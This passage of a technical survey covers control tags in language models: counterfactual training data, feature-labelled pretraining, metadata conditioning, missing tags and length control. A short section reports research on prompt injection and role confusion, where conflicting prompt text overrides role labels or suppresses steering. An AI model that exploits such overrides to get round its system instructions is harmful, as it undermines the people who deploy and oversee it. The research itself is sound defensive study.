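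The other two tasks in the study showed the same pattern. In one, the model wrote the next sentence of a meta-review, the summary that a conference official writes from several reviews of a paper. Nine tags named the sentence's purpose, such as "strength" or "weakness". In the other, the model wrote search ads for web pages, and nine tags named the type of appeal, such as price or location.

| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
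|---|---|---|---|
| Tag guessed from the prompt alone | 73% | 33% | 36% |
| Most common tag | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Follow rate, matched tags | 89.6% | 90% | 76% |
| Follow rate, mismatched tags | 64.1% | 75% | 65% |

The correlations here have ordinary causes. Meta-reviews often give a summary, then strengths, then weaknesses, and travel companies tend to advertise their location.

Conditional information explains the direction of these results but not their size. If 73% is close to the best possible accuracy without the headline tag, the tag still carried between 0.37 and 0.58 nats per example, so using it would have improved the model's predictions. A perfect predictor would have followed the tag every time, including in mismatched cases that were rare but not absent from training. The real model had a limited number of those cases to learn from, and it had also learned to guess from the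 articles, which partly worked.

### Two ways to break the correlation

Chai and colleagues tried two remedies meant to make every tag about equally likely for every prompt. Both change the training data, not the model's design.

Inverse propensity resampling makes rare combinations of prompt and tag more frequent. The propensity of an example is the probability of its tag given its prompt, which the classifier estimates. The procedure draws a new training set with replacement, weighting each example by one divided by its propensity. Suppose 100 similar articles each have an 80% chance of a long headline. The 80 with long headlines each have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the 20 with short ones each have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each group has a total weight of 100, so the article no longer predicts the headline's length.

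The other remedy, feedback-aware self-training (FAST), adds outputs that the original data lacks:

1. Train a model with tags in the usual way.
2. For each training prompt, use this model to generate an output for every tag value except the one the prompt already has.
3. Check each new output with a rule or classifier, and discard it if it does not match its tag.
4. Add the remaining outputs to the original data and train again.

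The new outputs are counterfactual examples because they show what the answer might have been under another tag. After this step, the same article may appear with both a short and a long headline, and only the tag distinguishes the two cases. Developers of models with switchable reasoning can do the same by pairing one question with an answer in each mode.

The table gives the follow rates over all tag values.

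| Training data | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Resampled | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| With filtered counterfactuals | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

Counterfactuals helped on all three tasks, and the text was as close to human-written references as before, or slightly closer. One article was about a Los Angeles earthquake app that had sent no warning. With the short tag, the ordinary model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?", which is 62 characters. The FAST model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite", which is 49 characters and fits the limit.

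Resampling helped much less, probably because it repeats the same few rare examples, which a model can memorise. To test this, Chai and colleagues used the same weights to draw 10,000 headline examples without repeats, and compared them with 10,000 drawn at random. The follow rate rose from 71.9% with the random sample to 74.2% with the weighted one, a larger gain than resampling had produced on the full set. Resampling also gives extra weight to labelling mistakes, because a wrong label often looks like a rare combination.

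The filter in step 3 was essential. It removed 38% of the generated headlines, 25% of the meta-review sentences and 40% of the ads. Without it, the follow rates fell by 7 to 12 points, and on headlines the result was worse than with no remedy. A filter with a much weaker classifier was still useful, giving follow rates of 86.1% for meta-reviews and 76.6% for ads.

The automatic scores are probably too high. For meta-reviews and ads, the same classifier filtered the training data and graded the results, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's errors. Professional judges who labelled the ads by hand found a follow rate of 52.1% for the original model and 58.4% for FAST. This improvement is half the size of the one measured automatically. The judges found no improvement from resampling.

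FAST also takes more compute to train, at 85 GPU-hours on the ads data compared with 30 for ordinary training, but generation is just as fast. Another method left the data unchanged and adjusted the probability of each token during generation to favour the chosen tag. It reached 82.7% on headlines, about the same as FAST, but produced only 8 outputs per second compared with FAST's 150.

Neither remedy makes sense if the prompt should restrict the attribute. Some meta-reviews have no author rebuttal to discuss, and a model that must write a "rebuttal process" sentence anyway will probably invent a rebuttal. A developer should add counterfactuals only for combinations that a user could reasonably want.

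### The same condition in larger models

Some of the closest parallels on larger models come from robotics, where a written instruction acts as the tag and a camera image acts as the prompt. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot data often comes from people repeating one task in one scene. If images of a cabinet always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", the instruction adds almost nothing to the image. The information it adds can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, which is near zero.

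To test this, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model without instructions and compared it with one that had them. On three test sets where each scene had a single task, the model without instructions succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of trials, almost as often as the full model, which succeeded in 92% to 98.8%. On a fourth set, where the same scene could call for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, the model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time and the full model 97.4%.

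The last figure is more encouraging than it may seem. The full model, trained on all four sets together, did use the instruction where the scene left the task open. The experiment doesn't show whether it would also follow an unusual instruction in a scene that had only ever had one task. Results in *LA4VLA* (2026) suggest it might not, since the robot model there moved in the instructed direction with the usual image but largely stopped doing so with a substituted one.

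In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a remedy much like FAST to a robot model with 3 billion parameters. For scenes in existing recordings, they used a vision-language model to generate other instructions that the robot could have followed, and a simpler robot controller to generate the matching movements. The training data then had several instructions for the same image, each with a different action. In tests with distracting objects on the table, the model trained on this data succeeded about twice as often as one trained without the additions. Without distractors, the two performed similarly, as expected if the scene alone showed what to do.

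Human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual navigation labels as correct, yet these labels still improved navigation. This is compatible with Chai and colleagues' result without a filter, because in both cases the added data helps if its tags are right often enough to break the old correlation. The required accuracy probably differs by task.

Similar shortcuts appear in chat models, which use role labels to separate the system's instructions from the user's text. Role labels are not control tags, because they name who wrote the text instead of a property of the output, but models also have to learn them from examples. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to follow the system text and treat the user text as material to work on. When they swapped the contents of the two roles, a model that used the labels should have changed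 its answer, but the outputs stayed largely the same. Certain kinds of task had always appeared under the system label in the training data, so the model could identify the instruction by its content.

Adding swapped examples to the training data improved the results but uncovered another shortcut. The model now treated whatever came first as the instruction, and it often failed if a few general sentences preceded the real one. Adding examples with such sentences reduced this problem too. Counterfactual data removes the correlations developers know about, but a model can still rely on one they haven't noticed.

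### The Mancelle models

Castillo and colleagues designed their pretraining to maximize conditional information. Their main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters, and a smaller one, Mancelle-400M, has 412 million.

The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. The researchers ran their training text through Gemma 3 4B and started with 65,536 of its features. They removed those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, kept about a quarter, and grouped similar ones. Mancelle-3B uses 844 groups, each with a description in words.

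Each document is split into segments of 128 Gemma tokens, and each segment has its own label. The label lists up to 48 of the segment's most active groups and up to 48 inactive ones. Both numbers vary at random so that the model does not learn to depend on a fixed count.

At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they also replaced the next segment with the continuation of another document. A passage about tax law might turn into one about birds. The context is then a poor guide to what follows, which raises H(Y | C), but the label still describes the new segment, which keeps H(Y | C, F) low. At these splices, the inactive part of the label lists features that the original continuation had and the new one lacks, which gives the model direct information that the expected text will not follow.

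The labels reach the model through the separate encoder, which text in the prompt can't alter. The decoder, which writes the text, can use the encoder's output at every step. The label is also renewed for every segment, whereas an ordinary tag appears once and then competes with a growing amount of text.

If nobody sets a label, the model predicts one for the next segment and uses that. The prediction depends only on the context, so it adds no information beyond the context. Castillo and colleagues conclude that their method can't lower the loss in ordinary generation. The method is useful because it teaches the model to depend on a signal that someone can set.

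Castillo and colleagues compared 400M-scale models with and without splicing. Splicing made a modest difference, increasing the strength of control by 12.2% at the highest setting with no loss of fluency. This fits the theory, but it also suggests that most of the control didn't depend on splicing. The labels already described each segment in detail, so they were very informative without it.

### A matched comparison

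To measure control, Castillo and colleagues asked each model ordinary questions while steering it towards an unrelated concept. For example, when steered towards "loans and mortgages", Mancelle-3B explained the price of Kobe beef by comparing it to "a blue-chip stock with favorable credit risk". A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. Its concept scores matched human annotators' scores exactly 60% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators matched each other.

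The fairest test used a text-only model with 399 million parameters, trained on the same data and with the same recipe as Mancelle-400M. The table gives each method's best concept score over 100 concepts.

| Model | Method | Concept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-400M | Label built from example texts | 1.51 | 0.85 |
| Mancelle-400M | Label built from a one-sentence description | 1.45 | 0.80 |
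| Text-only model | Written instruction | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Text-only model | Separate fine-tuning for each concept | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Text-only model | Steering vector | 1.43 | 0.05 |

Mancelle-400M expressed the concept about twice as strongly as the text-only model did with a written instruction, with similar fluency. The steering vector came close in strength only by making the text unreadable. A smaller control model, with the same decoder as Mancelle-400M and no encoder, gave nearly the same results as the larger one.

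Still, the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Mancelle-400M had both labels during pretraining and a separate channel for them, while the text-only models had neither. Splicing also seems to have made the text-only models slightly harder to steer, which would favour Mancelle. The experiment didn't include a model pretrained with the same labels written into the text as ordinary tags. It therefore shows that informative labels and a separate channel work well together, but not how much of the benefit a developer who can only add tags to the text should expect.

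### When the prompt pulls the other way

Conflicting text may override a tag that works with a neutral prompt, as "You foolish boy" did with the polite label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a similar conflict in chat models from four architectures, where a passage's style had more influence than its role label on which role the model internally assigned to it.

Castillo and colleagues measured such conflicts by adding text to the prompt that suppressed the concept in the reply. They used an automated search to generate this text and tested 50 of the 100 concepts. They mainly compared against Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size. They fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations, with the concept written into the prompt as either an instruction or a list of tags with levels. They also tested two stronger open models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, with a plain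 instruction.

| Model | How the concept was set | Concept score before | Share kept | Approximate score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Label from example texts | 1.31 | 92% | 1.2 |
| Mancelle-3B | Label from a description | 1.14 | 88% | 1.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Fine-tuned on instructions | 1.61 | 85% | 1.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Fine-tuned on tags | 1.13 | 73% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain instruction | 1.19 | 26% | 0.3 |
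| SmolLM3-3B | Plain instruction | 1.21 | 19% | 0.2 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, so it is only a rough guide, particularly because the first scores cover all 100 concepts.

Mancelle-3B kept the largest share of its control, but the instruction-tuned Pythia model probably still expressed the concept more strongly afterwards because it started from a higher score. A separate channel therefore had a small advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in this test. The advantage was much larger under stronger attacks, which removed far more of the control from both Pythia models than from Mancelle-3B.

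For someone who builds ordinary tags, the comparison between Pythia and the two stronger models may be more useful. Pythia is the weaker model overall, yet after fine-tuning on replies that followed a stated concept, it kept most of its control, whereas the others lost about three quarters or more. The steered conversations had paired each question with up to three different concepts, so a model could not predict the reply from the question alone and had reason to read the tag. The tag version did worse than the instruction version, but the comparison isn't clean, because the tags described the actual reply during training and were only the four closest matches to the concept's description at test time.

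### What the method costs

Mancelle-3B scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned Pythia model on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Mancelle-3B answered 35.0% of questions correctly and the Pythia model answered 38.6%. On an easy science test, they scored 55.0% and 59.6%, respectively. Castillo and colleagues attribute the drop to their small dataset, which the model went through nearly ten times.

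The smaller models make this explanation doubtful. Mancelle-400M and its text-only counterpart learned from the same documents, but the gap between them was wider.

| Benchmark | Mancelle-400M | Text-only, 399M |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 23.4% | 35.8% |
| MMLU | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Programming problems | 1.2% | 10.4% |

MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from the method itself. This may be because the model must predict its own labels when nobody sets them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that training with metadata can make a model worse at inferring hidden attributes from short prompts.

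Labelling also takes a lot of computation, because another model has to process all the training text. For Mancelle-3B, it took 5–10% of the computing budget, but only because the researchers reused each labelled document so many times. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Tags from rules or dataset records don't require running a labelling model.

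## What the model does when the tag is left out

Many users of a tagged model will set only some of the tags, or none. A model trained only on tagged text can then do worse than one trained without tags.

With x for the prompt, m for the tag and y for the output, tagged training teaches p(y | x, m), but an untagged prompt calls for p(y | x). In theory, the model could average over the possible tags, as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example:

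p(y | x) = Σ_m p(y | x, m) · p(m | x)

Training only on tagged text doesn't reward the model for computing this average. It also doesn't teach the model to estimate p(m | x), the probability of each tag given the prompt, because in pretraining the tag usually comes before the text. Counting the tag's own tokens in the loss doesn't help, because a model that predicts an opening tag learns how common each tag is, not which tag suits a given text. And if every training document opened with a tag, a prompt that opens without one is unlike anything in the training data.

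Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same news articles, one with a header that gave each article's web address, country and continent, and one without. The table shows their perplexity on new articles, counting only the article's own words. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training text | Tagged test articles | Untagged test articles |
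|---|---|---|
| With tags | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without tags | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The tagged model's loss is 0.054 nats per token lower than the comparison model's on tagged articles and 0.047 higher on untagged ones. It would do better on average if more than about 47% of articles had tags. These figures come from one pair of small models, so the exact threshold won't carry over to other systems.

Developers can handle missing tags in four main ways: by mixing untagged examples into training, finishing training on untagged text, teaching the model to write its own tag, or having another system supply one.

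### Finishing on untagged text

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document starts with a tag giving the domain name of its website. During the cooldown, which is the last 10%, the documents have no tags. The loss covers only the document's words, because early experiments showed that training on the tag's tokens slightly hurt later results.

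The cooldown continues the same run, with the same optimiser state and learning rate schedule. By then, the learning rate is about an eighth of its peak, so the updates are small. They are probably enough for the model to adapt to untagged text without losing what it learned about tags. Tags still have an effect after the cooldown, since adding a suitable invented web address to the prompts raised the average test score from 56.7 to 57.2.

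The main experiments used a model with 1.6 billion parameters and ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each prompt had five worked examples and no tag.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Standard, with more data | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Tagged text only | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| 90% tagged and 10% untagged, mixed at random | 160 billion | 56.4 |
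| MeCo, 10% cooldown | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo, 20% cooldown | 160 billion | 56.8 |
| MeCo, 30% cooldown | 160 billion | 56.2 |

MeCo matched a standard model trained on 50% more data, and it used 33% less computing time (1,536 GPU-hours instead of 2,304). The domain names take no extra work to collect because web datasets already include them.

When the training data included no untagged text, the average benchmark score was 5.4 points lower than with standard training. About three quarters of the total loss came from two tests. The score on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, dropped from 64.8 to 37.2, and the score on a set of hard science questions dropped from 42.7 to 28.8. The score on a test of truthfulness went up. A developer who checked only one or two benchmarks could easily miss the problem.

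Mixing the untagged 10% in at random worked nearly as well as saving it for the end. The difference of 0.3 points may be noise, since Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. When they repeated the last 10% of the standard run with different data, the averages ranged from 55.5 to 55.7, but repeating the whole run would probably produce more variation. Random mixing also lets developers use the model at any point in training, whereas a MeCo model needs a cooldown first, even for an interim test.

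MeCo's gain over standard training was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion. On two other web datasets, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 and 1.1 points. These improvements are consistent but small. MeCo did not improve the model's average prediction of untagged text, where perplexity was 13.3 with MeCo and 13.2 with standard training.

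Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues found with MeCo. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. With five worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model and the standard model both averaged 46.7. Without examples, the MeCo model scored 46.2 and the standard model 46.7. The two studies used different datasets and evaluation software, which might explain the different results.

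Their own version did show a gain. It tagged a random 90% of documents with full web addresses and put an empty pair of markers where the tag would go in the rest. With five examples, this model averaged 47.8, and it reached the standard model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. The empty markers are sensible because they explicitly signal that no tag is set, but they didn't improve the score on their own. A model trained with empty markers on every document scored the same as the standard one.

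A tag can help a model that later runs without it, and the benefit seems to come from grouping related documents. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the tag showed only which documents came from the same site, yet the average score stayed at 56.7. The groups need to be fairly narrow. Tags that gave only the ending of the address, such as "org", reduced the average to 56.2, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise reports that only fine-grained metadata made training faster.

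### Short prompts and hidden sources

Average scores can hide a weakness on short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* shows this using an artificial language, where the researchers knew the exact source of every text.

A grammar in this language expands a single symbol through five levels, replacing every symbol with two or three new ones at each level. For example, S might become A B, and A might become C D C. The symbols after the fifth level form the text. Each level has two alternative sets of rules, and a random choice between them at each level determines the grammar for the whole text. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and five labels, one per level, identify the grammar exactly.

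The researchers trained small models with no labels, the first label, the first three, or all five. For the models trained with labels, they hid all the labels in half of the training examples, which is a form of tag dropout. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled text and checked whether the completed text was grammatical.

| Labels in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
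|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| First only | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| First three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With five-symbol prompts, the models trained on three or five labels almost always failed. With prompts of 25 or 50 symbols, training on one or three labels improved results by 2 to 7 points. Training on all five never gave a clear advantage, so more detailed tags were not better here.

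To find out why, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict information from a model's activations. They froze each model, averaged its activations over five neighbouring symbols, and trained one probe per level to predict the label. At the start of a text, the probes did little better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but they did much better on the model trained without labels. After 50 to 100 symbols, most of this difference was gone.

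The researchers explain the pattern with the two factors in the averaging equation. Labels make p(y | x, m) easier to learn because they identify the grammar. But they also leave the model with less training in p(m | x), inferring the grammar from the text. A long prompt contains enough text to identify the grammar anyway, so the model benefits from having learned each grammar better. A short prompt doesn't, so the model's weakness in p(m | x) hurts its predictions.

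This explanation is plausible but incomplete. On unlabelled text, all the models had almost the same loss, even at the fifth symbol, where their ability to finish a text differed greatly. A single wrong symbol makes a text ungrammatical, so the completion test is much harsher than average loss, but that alone hardly explains a fall from 81% to zero. The result is a good reason to test generation from short prompts in addition to measuring loss.

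The results on real text point in the same direction, though much more weakly. These are the averages that Fan and colleagues found for untagged prompts:

| Tag in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |

Every tagged model did better relative to the standard model when the prompt was longer. But worked examples also show the model what kind of answer to give, so length may not be the only cause. The largest loss on short prompts was 0.9 points, far smaller than the collapse in the artificial language.

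### Letting the model write its own tag

If the prompt has no tag, the model can also write one itself. It first draws a tag from p(m | x) and then draws an answer from p(y | x, m). Over many samples, this produces the average in the equation above. To learn p(m | x), the model needs training examples that place the tag after the prompt.

Having the model write a tag before its answer does not by itself change the mix of answers. Suppose the stories in the pretraining data are split evenly among four settings, but 85% of the stories used for fine-tuning take place in a village. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards 85% village stories. If the model also learns its tags from the fine-tuning data, it will write the village tag 85% of the time, and the mix of stories will be the same as without tags.

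*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes a way to change the mix. Mode collapse is the tendency of fine-tuned models to keep giving similar answers. The researchers, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, wanted the model to keep the variety of the pretraining data while adopting the answering style of the fine-tuning data. In the story example, the model would still choose each setting a quarter of the time, but write the story in its new style.

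They did this in three steps:

1. During pretraining, a language model tagged each passage with details such as its topic, location and people. The new model learned to predict these tags from the preceding text, and then the passage from its tags.
2. During fine-tuning, each example contained a prompt, tags for the answer, and the answer. The loss left out the tags, so training did not directly push the model towards the narrower range of tags in this data. In 0.3% of examples, the loss included the names of the tags, but not their values, to keep the format stable.
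3. At inference, the model wrote tags and then an answer, and the researchers discarded the tags.

When asked for a story that began "Once upon a time", a model with standard fine-tuning wrote about a young girl named Alice in a tiny cottage. The model fine-tuned with tags first wrote "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein", then wrote a story about a woman named Amira who meets Mir Hussein.

To measure variety, the researchers had another language model describe each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including location, genre and main character. They then calculated the entropy of these words, which is higher when the stories differ more.

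| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, no tags | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Full method with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Full method, but no tags at inference | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

For the largest model, standard fine-tuning reduced the entropy by 1.68, while the method with tags reduced it by 0.26, or about 85% less. For the other two models, the reduction was 73% and 56% less than with standard fine-tuning. When the researchers skipped the tags at inference, the variety fell to roughly the level of standard fine-tuning or below. The variety therefore came from the choice of tags, and a service that turned off tag-writing to save time would lose that variety.

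Pretraining with the tags mattered too. A 1-billion-parameter model first trained on the tags during fine-tuning, where it also learned to predict them, reached only 7.06. This fits the village example, in which tags learned from narrow data reproduce that data's narrow range. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. The variety of the standard model's stories closely followed the number of topics, while the variety of the tagged model's stories depended on it much less.

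The extra variety had little effect on accuracy. Average scores on nine reasoning and knowledge tests were within about 1.5 points of standard fine-tuning at every model size, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. But the labelling took three days on eight H100 processors, while pretraining the largest model took two days on the same hardware. Developers can reuse the labels for other models, so the labelling time matters less for a large model or a series of models.

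Castillo and colleagues use self-written tags differently. While their model writes one segment, an extra output layer estimates the probability that each feature group will be active in the next. The model then treats the most likely groups as active and the least likely as inactive. Only the number of groups is random, with an average of about 12 before the limits apply. This favours the most expected continuation, so it is less suited to producing variety. The layer also scores each group separately, so the selected groups may not fit together.

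When the model writes its own tags, it infers them from the context, so the prompt has an influence that a fixed tag would remove. The model can also infer the wrong tag, as it may often have done with the format tags of D'souza and colleagues.

### Having another system add the tag

A prompt can lack information needed to answer it. For example, "When does the school year start?" has different answers in the United States and Australia, and the question doesn't specify which country the user means. The service may have this information, and it can add a country tag before the prompt reaches the model.

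Mukherjee and colleagues tested models on 1,700 questions whose correct answer depends on the country. Without a country in the prompt, a model can't change its answer between countries, so its success rate is zero by design. With location tags, their 3-billion-parameter model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases. A model trained without tags did so in 21.4% of cases when given the same information, so most of the benefit came from supplying the country rather than from training with tags.

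A second language model can add tags that depend on the wording of the request, for example by turning "keep it under 100 words" into a length tag. The main model doesn't need to change, but every request takes longer and costs more. The main model also can't distinguish a wrong guess from a deliberate choice by the user. This risk showed up in Li and Shardlow's text simplification experiment, where predicted tag values worked less well than one well-chosen set of defaults.

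### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on how often requests will have tags:

- **On nearly every request:** Train mostly on tagged text and have the service fill in missing tags, using known facts or tested defaults where possible. Keep about 10% of the training examples untagged in case a tag is missing.
- **On some requests:** Mix tagged and untagged examples throughout training. A reasonable starting point is to match the untagged share to the share of requests expected without tags, but not to go below 10%. The exact rate may not matter much, since D'souza and colleagues found little difference between 50% and 70%.
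- **Rarely or never:** Use tags in pretraining only if they are cheap and fine-grained, and finish on untagged text. Compare the result with a model trained without tags, especially on short prompts, because the gain is small and did not appear in every study.

In the last two cases, self-written tags are worth adding if untagged answers need more variety or if the model can infer the tag reliably. If the prompt doesn't contain enough information to infer the tag, the service should supply the tag or ask the user.

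## Length tags

Length is the easiest attribute to label, because a program can count the words in every training answer, but a length tag is much harder for a model to follow. The model writes one token at a time, and its input doesn't include a running word count. To stop at 200 words, it has to keep track of how much it has written and bring the text to a sensible end. In the headline experiment, even a tag with only two values, short and long, failed about a third of the time when the article suggested the other length.

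Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, divided writing to a set length into four skills: recognising separate words, counting them, planning how many to give each part, and fitting the text to the plan. They tested each skill separately in several chat models, including GPT-4o. Counting caused the largest share of the error and planning the smallest. The models could divide up the words well enough, but they lost track of how many they had written. Asking a model to note its count every few words made the count more accurate, but the notes disrupted the writing and could end it too early.

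### A tag at the start

The simplest design puts one tag in front of the answer. *Ruler* (2024) describes nine such tags, each a new token, for lengths of 10, 30, 50, 80, 150, 300, 500, 700 and more than 800 words. The method has three steps:

1. Count the words in each answer of an existing fine-tuning dataset.
2. Keep the answers that are very close to one of the nine lengths, such as 145 to 154 words for the 150-word tag, and put the tag directly before the answer.
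3. Fine-tune the model to write the tag and then the answer.

If a user asks for 150 words, the software writes the matching tag at the start of the answer and the model continues from there. If the user doesn't ask for a length, the model chooses a tag itself.

The researchers fine-tuned six models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and asked each one 2,000 questions with a target length. They counted an answer as a precise match if it was within 10 words of a target of up to 80 words, within 20 words of a target of 150 or 300, or within 10% of a target of 500 or 700. The share of precise matches rose by 28 percentage points on average, and from 29% to 56% for Llama 3 8B.

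This comparison favors the tags because the "before" figures come from each developer's own chat version of the model, which received a written request and had been trained on different data. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new training data, in which most answers were short.

A second test used 200 difficult requests and asked for each one at all nine lengths. It accepted wider ranges, such as 101 to 200 words for a target of 150. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

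| Target in words | Training examples with this tag | Chat version, written request | Ruler version, tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 23.5% | 84.0% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 12.5% | 73.0% |
| 150 | 20,000 | 50.5% | 87.5% |
| 300 | 10,333 | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| 500 | 2,317 | 57.0% | 71.0% |
| 700 | 497 | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| Over 800 | 8,082 | 30.5% | 36.5% |

The 700-word tag did worse than a written request, and none of the other five models followed it more than 24% of the time. The models probably never learned what the tag meant, because it had only 497 examples. The amount of data doesn't fully explain poor results, though, because the tag for more than 800 words had 8,082 examples and still worked poorly with Llama. Two of the other models followed that tag about 65% of the time.

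When Llama chose its own tag, its answers fell within the range 88% of the time, compared with an average of 69% for fixed tags. But the models mostly chose 150 or 300 words, and Llama followed fixed tags for those two lengths just as well, so the gap doesn't show that models follow their own tags better.

The tags had little effect on general ability. Most benchmark scores stayed within about 3 points of those for the same models fine-tuned without tags, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The largest drop was on a truthfulness test, where the Yi model's score fell from 55.3 to 49.9.

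### Marks along the way

With only a tag at the start, the model has to do all the counting itself. *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) adds hidden marks inside the answer that show how many words remain. For a target of 25 words with marks ten words apart, the opening mark shows 25, a mark after five words shows 20, another ten words later shows 10, and the last shows zero at the end. The model learns to write these marks along with the text, so it never has to count further than the next one. The paper mainly uses intervals of 20 words because shorter ones made little difference.

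A model that always stops at zero may stop mid-sentence. One reply about hotels reached its 18-word target by ending with the word "Any?". To prevent this, the researchers shifted the marks in 20% of the training examples so that zero came one word before the end. These examples taught the model that it could finish its sentence after reaching zero.

Their comparison is better controlled than the one in *Ruler*. Two versions of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, were trained on the same texts with the target length in the prompt, but only one had marks in its answers. The table gives the average error in words.

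| Target in words | News summaries, target only | News summaries, with marks | Everyday dialogue, target only | Everyday dialogue, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 0.60 | 2.01 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 3.21 | 0.72 | 7.15 | 0.79 |
| 130 | 7.38 | 1.00 | 18.51 | 2.07 |

The news summaries in this dataset average about 50 words, and the dialogue replies about 12. The marks matter most when the target length is far from the lengths the model saw in training, which is also when a user is most likely to need the tag. On customer service dialogues, where no reference reply in the test set was longer than 54 words, the marks reduced the error at a target of 130 words from 23.9 to 7.5 but did not eliminate it.

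The marks didn't reduce quality. GPT-4 gave the news summaries an average of 3.86 with marks and 3.82 without, and the dialogue replies 3.55 with and 3.41 without. These scores are for answers with the same target length as the human-written reference, so they don't measure the quality of a reply stretched to ten times its usual length.

### A reward for the right length

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to follow a number. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used it to control how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it finishes. Unlike a tag that only switches reasoning on or off, their prompt gives a length, such as "Think for 1024 tokens". During training, they drew this number at random between 100 and 4,000 for each maths problem and scored the model's output with

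reward = c − 0.0003 · |n_target − n_output|

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is a number of tokens. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.3, so a correct answer of the wrong length usually scores higher than a wrong answer of the right length.

*Ruler* takes each tag from an existing answer, so tags for long answers tend to appear with questions that call for long answers. L1 avoids this correlation without extra data because it chooses the number at random, regardless of the question.

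Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version to treat the number as a maximum:

reward = c · clip(α · (n_target − n_output) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1, and α sets how much each token changes the reward. A correct answer earns 0.5 at exactly the maximum length, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. A wrong answer earns nothing. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another reasoning model with both rewards, using five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

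The L1 model has 1.5 billion parameters. Aggarwal and Welleck tested the exact version with targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and tested it again after 500 more training steps.

| Test | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, more training | Root-mean-square error, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
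| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The 3% figure understates how far individual outputs missed their targets, because outputs that are too long cancel out outputs that are too short. For example, two outputs that miss by 20% in opposite directions have a mean error of zero. The root-mean-square error avoids this by squaring each miss before averaging. By that measure, a typical maths output missed its target by about 18%.

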